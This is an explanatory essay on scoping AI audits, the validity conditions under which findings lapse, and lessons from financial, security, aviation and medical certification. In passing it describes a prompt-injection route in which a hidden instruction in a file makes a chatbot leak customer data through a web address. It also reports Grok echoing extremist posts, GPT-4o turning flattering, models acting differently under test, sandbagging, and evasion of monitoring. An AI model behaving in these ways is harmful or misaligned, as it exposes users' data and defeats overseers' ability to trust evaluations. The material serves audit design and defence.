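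### Grok's sixteen hours

In July 2025 Grok, xAI's chatbot on the social network X, began praising Hitler and posting antisemitic remarks. On 12 July xAI said the cause was an update to code that ran before the model received a request, and that the fault was independent of the underlying language model. The update was active for 16 hours, during which old code made Grok susceptible to the views in users' posts, including extremist ones.

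xAI then ran experiments to find out which instructions were responsible. They included lines telling Grok not to be afraid of offending people who are politically correct, to reflect the tone and language of the post it was answering, and to reply like a human. These led it to echo hateful posts instead of refusing to engage with them. xAI removed the old code and changed the system. Outsiders have to take this explanation largely on trust, but if it is right, the hash of Grok's weights would have been the same before, during and after the incident. An audit of the model a week earlier could have been correct in every detail and still have given no warning.

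Less dramatic changes are common. In OpenAI's data, the rate of a typical misbehaviour varied more over the life of one model than between that model and the next. Williams and colleagues noted that OpenAI had updated its standing instructions and made other adjustments during those periods, so they couldn't tell how much of the variation came from users and how much from the company. Whatever the cause, a rate measured before launch might be out of date within weeks, even if the company keeps the same model.

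### Conditions, triggers and expiry

Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors attach to each finding its validity conditions, the facts that must stay true for the finding to hold. If a condition fails, the finding should lapse automatically. They would combine this with reviews after major changes or serious incidents, and with automated monitoring of the parts that change fastest.

In practice, the auditor and the developer would need to agree before release on which changes matter. A list for a chatbot might look like this:

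| Change | Findings that lapse | What to retest |
|---|---|---|
| The developer retrains the model | Most findings about its abilities and behaviour | The main tests, starting with those that had the narrowest margins |
| Someone edits the standing instructions | Findings about refusals, tone and advice | A fixed set of conversations, including hostile ones |
| The product gains a tool, data source or permission | Findings that assumed it lacked one | Accidents and attacks that use the new route |
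| The company relaxes a filter or its monitoring | Findings about misuse | Attacks on the complete product |
| Outsiders publish an attack that works | Findings about the safeguards it defeats | The same attack and variations on it |

When a finding lapses, nobody has current evidence for its conclusion, but the product hasn't necessarily become unsafe. The list depends on the developer reporting its changes. An expiry date helps with changes the developer fails to report or doesn't know about, such as a gradual change in who uses the product.

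Monitoring can catch some changes in a system's behavior after release. Suppose an audited chatbot gives bad advice in 1% of replies to a certain kind of question, and an auditor sends 500 such questions a day through an ordinary account. On a normal day, about five replies will be bad. If the auditor raises an alarm whenever 12 or more replies in a day are bad, there will be about two false alarms a year. If the true rate rises to 3%, about 15 replies a day will be bad, and the alarm will go off on roughly four days in five.

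A daily check could have missed most of the 16 hours when Grok was prone to imitating extremists, so a fast-changing product needs more frequent checks. The check would also have needed questions that triggered the behavior, which routine requests, such as for recipes, wouldn't have done.

### One new tool and two old conclusions

Suppose an auditor tests a chatbot that can read customers' files but can't open web pages or send messages. The auditor concludes that a malicious file can't make the chatbot send a customer's private data to a stranger, because the chatbot has no way to send anything. The auditor also concludes that the model can't guide a novice through making a particular pathogen, since it failed at much easier tasks even after the auditor switched off the filters and gave it a web browser and a library of scientific papers.

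Two months later the company lets the chatbot open web pages, so the conclusion about private data no longer holds. An attacker can hide an instruction in a file that tells the chatbot to open a web address containing the customer's data. The request alone sends the data to the site's owner. The chatbot may refuse, but nobody has tested that because it didn't matter before the change.

The conclusion about the pathogen still holds because the model has the same weights and the auditor had already tested it with a browser. If the auditor had tested it without one, the update would have invalidated both conclusions. Testers who give a model more tools than the product has today can therefore avoid a retest if the product gains those tools later.

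The auditor needs to repeat only the work on private data, perhaps by planting instructions in a few hundred files and watching which addresses the chatbot tries to open. The auditor can quickly decide what to repeat only if they recorded the reason for each conclusion. If the report said only "no serious risks found", the whole report would have to lapse.

### Can anyone afford to retest?

One objection to repeating the audit after every change is that companies change their products too often. If a company makes 200 changes a year and each audit takes 15 person-days, the audits will take 3,000 person-days a year, which is full-time work for nearly 14 people on one product. Retesting would also delay urgent repairs. A company that finds a dangerous fault shouldn't have to wait two weeks for permission to fix it.

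Financial auditors can't check every receipt either, so they concentrate on material errors, meaning those large enough to affect the decisions of people who rely on the accounts. An AI auditor could likewise retest only when a change could plausibly alter a conclusion. Regulators of certified software and medical devices already sort changes in roughly this way. Suppose 170 of the 200 changes need only an automated check, 25 need two days of targeted testing and five need the full fifteen days. The total falls to 125 person-days, a little over half of one person's working year. Urgent repairs could go live at once, with the affected findings suspended until someone tests them.

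The threshold for retesting should be lower for a model that passed narrowly than for one that passed by a wide margin. The size of an edit is a poor guide to whether a retest is needed, because a few lines of instructions were enough to change Grok's behavior.

Small changes can also add up. If each of 30 updates raises a failure rate by 3% of its current value, no single update looks material, but together they multiply the rate by about 2.4. The automated checks should therefore compare each new version with the one the auditor examined, rather than with the previous version. The developer has an interest in calling its own changes immaterial, so the auditor should set the threshold for a material change before release, when neither side knows which updates will exceed it.

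## How do other fields limit what an audit certifies?

Each year, financial auditors set a threshold for what counts as material, and engineers and medical regulators have their own rules for which changes matter. In any field, a reader of an audit needs to know what it covers, which criteria it applies, how much confidence it gives, and what happens when the thing audited changes.

### What a financial auditor signs

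A company's annual audit certifies its financial statements, not the company as a whole. The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board writes auditing rules that many countries use. Under its *International Standard on Auditing 200*, the auditor gives an opinion on whether the statements follow the relevant accounting rules in all material respects. The opinion doesn't assure readers that the company will survive or that its managers run it well.

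Whether an error is material depends on its nature as well as its size. A £20,000 discrepancy in a large supermarket chain's accounts would hardly matter to investors if a clerk had entered a delivery twice, but it might if the chief executive had secretly paid himself the money. Auditors aren't responsible for detecting errors that are immaterial to the accounts as a whole.

A financial audit provides reasonable assurance, which the standard defines as "high, but not absolute". The auditor examines a past period and dates the report, and the next year's accounts need a new audit.

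### How many invoices to check

Suppose a company's books show that customers owe it £50 million, and the auditor wants to know whether £1 million or more of this is fictitious. In a common method called monetary unit sampling, the auditor treats every pound as a separate item, picks pounds at random and checks the invoices that contain them. If 2% of the pounds were fictitious, the chance that 150 random pounds would all be genuine is

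0.98¹⁵⁰ ≈ 5%

So 150 clean results let the auditor conclude with 95% confidence that less than £1 million is fictitious. This is the rule of three again, since 3 divided by 0.02 is 150.

Auditors can check fewer invoices if they have other evidence. "Audit risk" is the risk of giving a clean opinion on accounts that are materially wrong. Some auditors estimate it with a simple formula:

Audit risk = risk of a material error × risk that the auditor's checks miss it

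Suppose the auditor examines how the company issues and approves invoices, and puts the chance of a material error at 50%. To keep audit risk at 5%, the auditor can now accept a 10% chance of missing such an error, which requires checking about 115 invoices. The 50% is the auditor's judgement, and the IAASB warns that such risks can't be measured precisely.

AI testers can use the same arithmetic, but the auditor samples from a complete list of existing invoices, while the testers have no such list of what people will ask the model after its release.

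### Limited and reasonable assurance

Companies also hire auditors to check other claims, such as how much carbon dioxide they emit. The IAASB's *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013) allows two grades of assurance. For reasonable assurance, the auditor gathers enough evidence to state a positive opinion. For limited assurance, the auditor does less work and reports only whether they found anything that suggests a material error. The auditor's report must state that limited assurance is "substantially lower" than reasonable assurance.

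Even for limited assurance, the auditor has to plan work that will meaningfully increase readers' confidence. If something suggests a material error, the auditor has to keep investigating until they can rule it out or confirm it.

Auditors can give both reasonable and limited assurance in one report. The IAASB's *ISSA 5000 Sustainability Assurance Illustrative Reports* (2025) includes an example of this for a listed company's sustainability report. An auditor of an AI system could similarly give reasonable assurance that the released weights match the tested ones, but only limited assurance about the developer's account of its monitoring.

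Accountants also perform "agreed-upon procedures" engagements, in which they carry out a list of checks and report the results without giving assurance or drawing a conclusion. Most AI evaluations are closest to this kind of engagement. For example, an evaluator might report that a checkpoint completed four of 120 hacking tasks and leave the reader to decide what that means.

### When a company restricts the auditor's work

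The IAASB's *International Standard on Auditing 705 (Revised)* sets out what auditors must do if managers withhold evidence. They first ask the managers to lift the restriction. If the managers refuse, the auditors normally tell the board and look for another way to get the evidence. If that fails and the gap could affect only a limited part of the accounts, they give a qualified opinion. If the effects could be both material and pervasive, they withdraw or, if they can't, issue a disclaimer, which means they give no opinion. Auditors also choose between qualifying and disclaiming when the gap results from the timing of their work and nobody is to blame.

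ISAE 3000 provides the first two phrases in this table and ISA 705 the other three.

| Conclusion | When auditors use it | Typical wording |
|---|---|---|
| Reasonable assurance | Strong evidence and no material error | "prepared, in all material respects, in accordance with the applicable criteria" |
| Limited assurance | Less work, and no sign of a material error | "no matter(s) has come to the attention of the practitioner" |
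| Qualified | A material error or gap in the evidence, confined to part of the accounts | for a gap, "except for the possible effects of the matter(s)" |
| Adverse | Material errors that affect the accounts as a whole | "do not present fairly" |
| Disclaimer | A gap that could affect the accounts as a whole | "does not express an opinion" |

ISA 705 also stops a disclaimer of opinion from looking like an audit. Auditors who disclaim must write that they were "engaged to audit" the accounts, not that they audited them. They also can't include a clean opinion on one part of the accounts in the same report, because it would contradict their refusal to judge the whole. In extremely rare cases, they must disclaim even if they have enough evidence about each uncertainty, because they can't tell how the uncertainties might combine.

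Apollo Research's decision to give no formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 was close to a disclaimer. Under the auditors' rule, the system card would list Apollo as "engaged to assess" the model, and readers would be less likely to mistake that for an endorsement.

ISAE 3000 generally bars an auditor from accepting a job as an assurance engagement if the company's restrictions are clear from the start and would probably lead to a disclaimer. Few AI evaluators could follow that rule strictly and still see unreleased models.

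### The expectation gap

When a company collapses soon after a clean audit, investors ask why the auditors didn't warn them. Accountants use the term "expectation gap" for the difference between what the public expects from an audit and what auditors promise.

ISA 200, the auditing profession's standard, states that financial auditors have no power to search a building and aren't trained to authenticate documents, and that managers who conspire to forge records may deceive them. It adds that the later discovery of a material error doesn't by itself show that the auditors broke the standards.

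The argument is partly sound, because even a 5% risk of error means that some properly conducted audits will miss something. It also suits auditors, because a narrow promise is easier to keep. But the IAASB does not accept difficulty, time or cost in themselves as valid reasons to omit a procedure that has no alternative, and it does not let auditors use the limits of auditing to justify weak evidence. AI evaluators who get only a few days with a model often have to omit such procedures.

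### How Windows NT got a security rating without its network

The Common Criteria are an international standard for evaluating the security of computer products. The vendor defines the exact product, version and configuration that a laboratory will examine (the "target of evaluation"). The vendor also states which threats the product should resist and what it assumes about the product's surroundings, for example that only trusted staff can reach the machine. Groups of buyers can limit these choices by publishing standard requirements for a type of product, such as firewalls.

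Evaluators examine a product at one of seven levels, which describe how thorough the examination was, not how secure the product is. The certificate covers only the evaluated version and configuration. A vendor that changes the product analyses the effects of the change, and a major change needs a new evaluation.

The best-known misread security rating predates the Common Criteria. In the summer of 1995, the National Security Agency's (NSA) evaluation centre gave Windows NT 3.5 a C2 rating under the Orange Book, an earlier US government standard. Among other things, a C2 system had to identify each user, let users control access to their files and record who did what. Microsoft's *C2 Security Overview* says that the rating covered NT as a standalone computer and that its networking functions were still being evaluated. It also describes the server version as a "network operating system".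 Novell, a competitor, pointed out that the evaluated machines had no network adapters.

Microsoft had also left some components of Windows NT out of the C2 evaluation. Its support article *C2 evaluation and certification for Windows NT* said that these components would have passed and that the company had omitted them to save time by reducing the NSA's workload.

Route Fifty's *C2 rating aside, NT isn't secure* (1995) described another gap. Someone who started a computer from a floppy disk could read, copy or delete the files on its hard drive without running NT or its protections. The NSA said that no system could get a C2 rating unless the software and hardware prevented this. Microsoft's certification chief explained that the two Compaq computers used in the evaluation had their floppy drives disabled.

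The Defense Information Systems Agency was then planning to install NT across a 6,500-node network. A contractor it had hired to review NT's security concluded that the floppy problem kept the system from providing the required C2 features. The agency's chief information officer said she hadn't known about this conclusion and had approved the installations. "We look to NSA for authority on these matters," she said. The rating may have been right for the computers the NSA examined, but she was relying on it for a network and for computers that might have working floppy drives.

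In December 1999 the government gave Windows NT 4.0 the same rating, this time including networked computers. According to Microsoft's *Windows NT 4.0 and C2*, the evaluation covered NT 4.0 with Service Pack 6a and one further patch, on four models of Compaq server, in six configurations. Buyers could easily check whether their machine was covered, and many would have found that it was not. Microsoft had been selling NT 4.0 since 1996, and Windows 2000 went on sale less than three months after the rating.

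### Penetration tests

In a penetration test, a company hires security experts to break into its systems and report how they did it. The two sides first agree in writing on the targets, dates and permitted methods. This agreement also protects the testers, because breaking into a computer without permission is usually a crime.

For example, a shop might give testers ten days to attack its website and 40 computers, but exclude the payroll server and forbid them to trick its staff. If the testers find a password for the payroll server on day three, they have to ask before using it. A criminal could use the password immediately, and could spend six months on the attack.

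Penetration testers report the flaws they found and usually don't certify the rest of the system. Companies repeat the tests because their systems change and attackers learn. The payment-card industry's security standard, for instance, generally requires a test at least every twelve months and after any significant change.

AI red-teaming is similar enough to penetration testing that red teams could use these agreements with few changes. The shop's agreement lists the payroll server as excluded, and a red-teaming agreement could likewise list the tools, languages and types of harm that the testers do not test.

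### Approving a part without approving its installation

A technical standard order is a minimum performance standard that the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) sets for a type of aircraft part, such as a seat or a radio. A manufacturer that meets the standard can get approval for the part's design and production, but that approval doesn't permit anyone to install the part in a particular aircraft. Whoever installs an approved seat still has to show, for example, that the floor can hold it and that a passenger's head wouldn't hit the wall in front during a crash. As the Boeing 737 MAX showed, a separate review of the installation helps only if the reviewers know how the part will behave once installed.

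The manufacturer can make minor changes to an approved part without new FAA approval. If a change is big enough to need a substantially complete new investigation, the manufacturer has to apply for a new approval and give the part a new type or model designation. AI developers have no such naming rule. An OpenAI update made GPT-4o more flattering toward users, but the model was still called GPT-4o.

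Carmakers face a similar problem when suppliers design a component before knowing which car it will go into. ISO 26262, the international standard for the safety of electrical and electronic systems in road vehicles, lets suppliers develop the component "out of context" if they write down their assumptions about the car. A supplier of brake electronics might assume that the car will respond to a fault signal within 50 milliseconds. The carmaker must confirm that assumption when it installs the component. If the car takes 200 milliseconds, someone has to change the car or the component, or show that the longer delay is safe.

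For random hardware failures at level D, the strictest of its four safety levels, ISO 26262 suggests a target of less than one dangerous failure in 100 million hours. It has no equivalent figure for software mistakes. Engineers have to rely on how carefully they specified, wrote and checked the software, because testing alone can't demonstrate such low failure rates.

A model could be treated as a component developed out of context. Its developer might state that it tested the model assuming that a pharmacist approves every order and that the model can't see other customers' records. A pharmacy chain that builds an assistant on the model would have to confirm that both assumptions hold. If the chain lets the assistant place orders without a pharmacist's approval, it couldn't rely on the developer's safety finding for orders.

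### Approval for a stated use

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews a medical product for a particular purpose. It might clear software that checks adults' brain scans for signs of a stroke, but the clearance wouldn't show how well the software works on children or whether it can find tumours. Doctors can often use approved products for other purposes, but they can't assume that the FDA's review covers those uses.

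For the riskiest medical devices, the manufacturer must provide "reasonable assurance" that the device is safe and effective. Here the term is a legal standard, not the level of confidence that accountants mean by it. Most devices that the FDA reviews before sale take an easier route, where the manufacturer shows that the device is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on the market. The FDA's decision can therefore depend partly on how good the older device was.

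Regulators also monitor products after approval, because trials are too small to reveal every problem. By the rule of three, a side effect that appears in none of 3,000 trial patients could still affect 1 in 1,000 people. Device manufacturers must report deaths and serious injuries that their products may have caused, usually within 30 days of learning about them. The FDA can also order further studies of some devices.

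Software that keeps learning or is updated often posed a problem for this system, because a significant change can require a new review. Congress authorised pre-agreed change plans in 2022, and the FDA published final guidance on them for AI devices in December 2024. In the plan, the manufacturer describes the changes it expects to make, how it will test each one, and the risks they might create. If the FDA accepts the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without another application.

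For the stroke software, the plan might let the manufacturer release a version retrained on images from a new brand of scanner if it still detects at least 95% of strokes in a fixed set of scans. The plan wouldn't cover extending the software to detect tumours, because that would change its intended use.

### The fields compared

| Field | What is certified | Against what | With what confidence | What happens after a change |
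|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial auditing | A company's accounts for a past period | Accounting rules | High but not absolute | The next year's accounts get a new audit |
| Common Criteria | One version of a product in a stated configuration | The vendor's claims or buyers' shared requirements | One of seven depths of examination | Major changes need a new evaluation |
| Penetration testing | Usually nothing, because testers only report flaws | Agreed targets and rules | No general assurance about other flaws | The company commissions another test |
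| Aircraft parts | The part, but not its installation | The FAA's minimum performance standard | The part met the required tests | Major changes need a new approval and designation |
| Car components out of context | A component, subject to assumptions about the car | Safety requirements under ISO 26262 | One of four safety levels | The supplier and carmaker reassess the affected safety work and assumptions |
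| Medical devices | A device for a stated use | Safety and effectiveness, or equivalence to an older device | Depends on the device's risk and the route to market | Significant changes need a new review, unless an accepted plan covers them |

### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

Auditors in most of these fields work from criteria agreed before the audit begins. ISAE 3000 makes this a condition of assurance work. The criteria must be relevant, complete, reliable, neutral, understandable and available to readers. If no suitable criteria exist, the auditor generally can't accept the job as an assurance engagement.

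The question "Is this chatbot safe to release?" would fail that test today. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) describes AI standards and evaluation methods as still in their early stages. A developer's safety framework contains criteria, but they may not be neutral if the developer can choose the thresholds and later change them.

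British law required companies to have auditors from 1900, decades before the profession issued formal accounting standards, and auditors' experience helped to shape those standards. This is a good reason to start auditing narrow claims about AI now, such as whether the developer ran the tests it describes, without waiting for perfect standards. It is a weaker reason to certify safety, because early auditors could at least check a company's cash records against the cash it held.

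AI models also change faster than most of the products in the table. Microsoft began working with the NSA on Windows NT in 1992 and got its first rating three years later. Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that a major AI model comes out about every 110 days. They judge that conclusions about a model go out of date fastest, those about systems such as access controls last longer, and those about how a company makes decisions last longest. They didn't measure these rates, but if they are right, the yearly cycle of financial auditing suits a developer's controls better than its models.

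The medical approach of approving a product for a stated use is hard to apply to general-purpose AI. The FDA can ask what a brain-scan program is for, but people use the same chatbot to write poems, check symptoms and repair databases. A developer could list approved uses, but most of what customers do might then be "off-label". The approach fits products with a narrow purpose much better, even if they contain a general-purpose model.

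Behaviour that adapts to the audit also occurs in other fields. Bookkeepers know when they are being audited, and Volkswagen's software detected emissions tests. Financial auditors respond by getting evidence from people the company doesn't control, for instance by writing directly to its bank. AI auditors have fewer independent sources. A cloud company could confirm how much computing power a developer had rented, but no outside party can confirm what a model would have done if it hadn't recognised a test.

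Clients and sometimes investors can also sue financial auditors for careless work, and in the United States a board inspects the firms that audit public companies and can punish them. Brundage and colleagues propose a similar "auditor of auditors" for AI, with the power to revoke accreditation. Until such a body exists, an AI evaluator risks mainly its reputation if it overstates a conclusion, but may lose access to the next model if it is too blunt.

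### What AI auditors can borrow now

| Practice | Can AI auditors use it now? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Naming the exact version and configuration | Yes | The developer only has to disclose them |
| Qualifying or withholding a conclusion after restricted access | Yes | The auditor can decide this alone, if its contract lets it publish |
| Listing targets, dates and forbidden methods | Yes | Penetration testers already have a workable format |
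| Stating assumptions for the companies that build on a model | Yes | Those companies can check many of them |
| Agreeing a change plan in advance | For narrow products | The plan needs a stable purpose and measures of success |
| Giving limited or reasonable assurance | For narrow claims | Suitable criteria exist for some claims, but not for overall safety |
| Approving a model as a component | Not yet | There is no agreed minimum performance standard |

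AI auditors could also adopt the accountants' rules on representations immediately. Under ISAE 3000, the auditor asks the company to confirm in writing that it has shared all the relevant information it knows of. The auditor must also consider whether each statement about a material matter is reasonable, fits the other evidence and comes from someone likely to know. When METR relied on OpenAI's answers about training, it could have asked who had supplied each answer and how they knew.

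Limited assurance is the easiest practice to misuse. An accountant who writes "nothing came to our attention" has had to follow up any sign of a material error, so the phrase is less modest than it sounds after a three-day test. An AI evaluator that sees something odd on the last afternoon and then loses access can't follow it up. It should report a finding without assurance, or qualify its conclusion and describe what it saw.

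Materiality will probably be the hardest idea to transfer to AI audits. Accountants can add up errors because they measure nearly all of them in money, but an AI auditor has no common unit for comparing a small rise in epidemic risk with a thousand cases of bad medical advice.

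## How should the scope of an AI audit be written down?

AI auditors have no common unit for adding up different harms, but they can tell readers exactly which harms they looked for and how. Brundage and colleagues want every audit report to include a scope section listing the risks the auditors assessed, what they excluded, and why. A full scope statement needs more than this list, because readers can misunderstand an audit in other ways too.

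### The fields and the misreadings they prevent

| Field | What the auditor writes | Misreading it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Object and configuration | The checkpoint, standing instructions, tools, harness and settings | The finding covers everything sold under the same name |
| Safeguards | Which safeguards were on and which were off | A refusal shows that the model lacks the ability |
| Access | Black-box, grey-box or white-box, the type of account, and any internal documents | The auditors could look inside the model |
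| Dates and effort | Days of access, days of work, number of people and number of runs | A week of access meant a week of testing |
| Threat models | Who might cause which harm, and by what route | "Cyber" means every kind of hacking |
| Exclusions | What the auditors left out, with the reason for each | A risk that the report doesn't mention must be small |
| Elicitation | Attempts per task, token budget, and other harnesses tried | The model can do no better than its score |
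| Representations | What the developer asserted, and which conclusions need it to be true | The auditors checked everything in their report |
| Decision threshold | The result that would have changed the conclusion, and who chose it | Any low score is low enough |
| Result | Counts, a confidence interval, and any runs thrown out | A small difference between two models is real |
| Assurance level | How much confidence the work supports | The auditors vouch for the whole company |
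| Validity conditions | Changes that end the finding, and an expiry date | The finding covers next month's version |
| Independence | Who paid, and who could edit or block the report | The auditors were free to publish anything they found |

*What information should AI evaluators share?*, a post from Canada's innovation ministry (ISED), proposes a shorter minimum. Evaluators would state their purpose and method, the model and its settings, the limits of the result, and any conflicts of interest. To show why uncertainty matters, the post describes a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly. On another set of similar questions, its score could plausibly fall between 74% and 89%, so another model that got 87 right isn't necessarily better.

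Auditors can easily forget to state the threshold because they, unlike the reader, already know what they were worried about. They should write it down before testing, since someone who picks a threshold after seeing the score can always set it just beyond that score. Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors register their questions, measures and criteria for success in advance, as scientists do with some experiments.

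The scope should include the reason for each exclusion, which matters almost as much as the exclusion itself. Readers learn something about a developer if it refused access, and auditors who left out a risk because they judged it to be small have made a finding that needs evidence.

### Rewriting one sentence

In this invented example, the system card for Calder's model Heron 2 contains the sentence "Outside experts tested the model for cyber risk and found it safe." The experts work for an evaluator called Northgate.

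"The model" could mean any of several versions of Heron 2. Northgate tested a checkpoint called H2-0412, from which Calder had removed the refusal training and filters. The sentence can therefore begin, "Northgate tested checkpoint H2-0412 of Heron 2, without refusal training or filters." Readers can then tell that Northgate didn't test the product on sale, and that the model didn't fail tasks by refusing them.

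"Cyber risk" could cover anything from phishing emails to an attack on a power station. Northgate asked only whether the model could break into a small company's network without human help, so the scope statement should include that question.

"Found it safe" has to go altogether. Northgate gave the model ten simulated break-ins, each of which would take a professional more than eight hours, and the model solved one. Under Calder's published policy, a model that can solve half of such tasks needs extra security. The sentence now reads:

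> Northgate tested whether checkpoint H2-0412 of Heron 2, without refusal training or filters, could break into a small company's network without human help. The checkpoint solved one of ten difficult tasks. Calder's policy requires extra security for a model that can solve half of them.

This is already much better than the original, but a reader still can't tell how hard Northgate tried, what it skipped or what it took on trust. With the remaining fields, the statement might read:

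> Northgate tested checkpoint H2-0412 of Heron 2 from 13 to 17 April 2026. Calder had removed this copy's refusal training and filters. Two testers worked full time and could read the model's reasoning but not its weights. We tested whether the model could break into a small company's network without human help. It made six attempts at each of ten simulated break-ins that take a professional more than eight hours, with up to 20 million tokens per attempt. We used our own harness and also tried Calder's on three of the tasks, where the model did no better. The model solved one of the ten tasks in at least one attempt. If the tasks are a random sample of such break-ins, the 95% confidence interval for the share it can solve is 0.3% to 44.5%. Calder's policy requires extra security if the model can solve 50%. We did not test how much the model helps a human hacker, because that needs volunteers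 and more time. We did not test Calder's filters or account monitoring, because Calder gave us no ordinary accounts. We read 20 of the 60 runs for signs that the model was holding back and found none. Calder's head of evaluations told us that the version on sale differs from this copy only in its safeguards, and that Calder knows of no method that would greatly improve the model's hacking. We checked neither statement, and our comparison with the threshold depends on both. We give no assurance about Heron 2's overall safety. These results lapse if Calder retrains the model or changes its hacking tools, and in any case on 17 October 2026. Calder paid our costs. It could ask us to remove trade secrets but not results, and it asked for no changes.

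Anyone can look up Calder's policy to confirm the 50% threshold, or see whether the expiry date has passed. Another evaluator with the same access could repeat the runs. Only Calder, or an auditor with much deeper access, could confirm the statements about the version on sale and about better methods.

Unlike "found it safe", the longer version also shows how close the result was. If the model had solved one more task, the interval would have run from 2.5% to 55.6%, and Northgate could no longer have been 95% confident that the model was below the threshold. Extra attempts at the same ten tasks wouldn't narrow the interval, because most of the uncertainty comes from having so few tasks.

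### Four levels of assurance

Northgate gave no assurance, but an auditor with more time and access could. Accountants have two grades of assurance, and Brundage and colleagues propose four for AI, called AI Assurance Levels (AALs). At each higher level, auditors get more information and rely less on the company's word.

| Level | Duration | Access | What it can detect | What it can't detect | Estimated cost |
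|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Black-box access to several versions, the model's reasoning, control over filters, some internal information | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal, basic failures of safeguards | Abilities that need skilled elicitation, undisclosed systems, deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Grey-box access, samples of training logs, records of computing use, interviews across the company | Negligence, cherry-picked results, gaps between policy and practice | Problems in anything the auditors didn't sample, sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
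| AAL-3, high | Several years | White-box access to all models, authority to examine any system or decision | Most concealment, large undisclosed training runs | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs, inspections at short notice, several independent teams | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Evasion methods that nobody has thought of | Several million dollars a year |

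Brundage and colleagues attach "very high uncertainty" to the cost estimates. In January 2026 they considered AAL-1 achievable immediately and expected AAL-2 to be achievable by the middle of the year. They thought AAL-3 might be possible in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027 if serious investment began soon. They recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies.

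The example conclusions for each level shift from describing a system to describing a company. After a three-week AAL-1 audit, an auditor might write, "we found no evidence that the system can reliably assist with novel cyberattacks". An AAL-2 auditor could report having reproduced the company's tests of the model's abilities and confirmed that the company followed its release procedure. An AAL-3 auditor could rule out any undisclosed training run above an agreed size. An AAL-4 auditor could confirm that the company had kept to agreed limits on retraining models for dangerous abilities, even allowing for attempts to cheat.

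The AAL-1 example also shows why a level can't replace the other fields. It gives the time and the type of access, but a reader still needs to know which version the auditor tested, whether the filters were on, and what "reliably" and "novel" mean. If the filters were on, the lack of evidence might be due more to the filters than to the model.

A high assurance level is also easy to mistake for a good result. An AAL-3 auditor could be highly confident that a company's safeguards are terrible. People can misread the seven levels of the Common Criteria in the same way.

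Many current tests don't reach even the lowest level, AAL-1. An evaluator with three days of black-box access and no internal information falls well short of it, as does Northgate with five days. Brundage and colleagues concede that some standards in other fields wouldn't count an AAL-1 engagement as an audit. An evaluator below that level should describe the tests and leave out the label.

### What three reporting proposals ask for

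AEF-1 is a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluation organisations. It deals largely with the relationship between evaluator and developer. SecureBio, which helped write the standard, has published examples of how it applies it. For each assessment, SecureBio discloses which configurations it tested, how long it had access, and how any shortage of access affected its judgement of the risk. It also discloses its funding, chooses its own methods, and states whether any redactions materially affect its conclusions.

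*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard for the reports that developers publish about their models. Under this standard, reports should explain clearly what an evaluation tests, how the evaluators ran it and how the results inform decisions. The first version covers chemical and biological benchmarks. According to GovAI's page on the paper, 23 experts from governments, civil society, universities and AI companies advised on it.

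Barnett and Thiergart want regulators to require developers to publish and justify the assumptions they make when they conclude from test results that a model is safe, with outside experts reviewing the justifications. Besides their three assumptions about existing models, they list seven for anyone who uses today's tests to predict the safety of future models. One is that warning signs will appear long enough before a dangerous ability for someone to notice them and stop. Barnett and Thiergart think nobody can currently justify this assumption, because nobody can predict how long the gap will be, or whether there will be one.

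Suppose a model scores 30% on a virology test and its developer concludes that the model can't help a novice make a pathogen. AEF-1 would help a reader find out whether the evaluator had enough access and who paid for the work. STREAM would help the reader find out what the questions covered and how the score affected the decision to release the model. Barnett and Thiergart would ask why a model that fails a written test couldn't still talk someone through the laboratory work.

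All three proposals reject the bare score, and each leaves gaps that another partly fills.

| Proposal | Strongest on | Weakest on |
|---|---|---|
| AEF-1, as SecureBio applies it | Access, funding, control of the text, redactions | The threshold for a decision, and the changes that would end a finding |
| STREAM | How a test works and how its result informs decisions | Tests outside chemistry and biology, and the evaluator's terms of work |
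| Declared assumptions | Whether the result supports the claim of safety | Dates, effort, funding and statistical uncertainty |

SecureBio's list contains only examples from AEF-1, so the full standard may cover more. Neither that list nor Barnett and Thiergart's paper provides for an expiry date, but Brundage and colleagues' validity conditions do.

Barnett and Thiergart also propose by far the harshest penalty for unjustified assumptions. They think development of a high-risk system shouldn't continue unless the assumptions very probably hold. Since they believe several can't currently be justified, a regulator that enforced this rule would have to stop a lot of work, and developers would resist. Their paper also contains a milder rule that any auditor could adopt today. If nobody can justify an assumption, the evaluator can still run the test and publish the result, but shouldn't use it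 to argue that the system is safe. Northgate could follow this rule by listing "a model that fails our simulations would also fail against a real company" as an assumption it hadn't justified.

Governments haven't settled on a format. AISI's summary of a discussion among evaluators leaves open what evaluators should share and how flexible report templates should be. ISED mentions a template from the American institute, CAISI, but warns that overly rigid rules could encourage gaming.

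### METR's report on GPT-5

In its August 2025 evaluation of GPT-5, METR made an early attempt to write down what it had taken on trust. It concluded that further incremental development of similar models was unlikely to lead to automated AI research or to "rogue replication", in which a model keeps itself running without human help.

METR's own tests weren't enough for that conclusion, so it gave OpenAI an "assurance checklist" of questions. The answers covered the abilities OpenAI expected the model to have, the pressures the model was under in training, the best ways to elicit its performance, and what it could do inside the company. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), these answers increased METR's confidence that the measured abilities and its monitoring results weren't misleading.

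METR used the same approach for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max that November and published a table of OpenAI's answers beside the assumptions they supported. The table below lists each main answer with the conclusions that would be weaker if that answer were false.

| What OpenAI asserted | What would weaken if it were false |
|---|---|
| It had not suppressed the relevant abilities, or directly trained the model to hide misaligned reasoning | METR's use of the model's reasoning as evidence against sandbagging |
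| It had shared any method it knew of that drastically improved performance, and knew of nothing that directly contradicted METR's core results | The claim that the measured time horizon was not far too low |
| It did not rely on the model for critical safety work, and kept some human oversight of security-critical functions | The claim that the model had no unexpectedly easy way to sabotage evidence or security |
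| Confidential information about METR's assumptions | The 20-hour upper bound on the next six months of progress |

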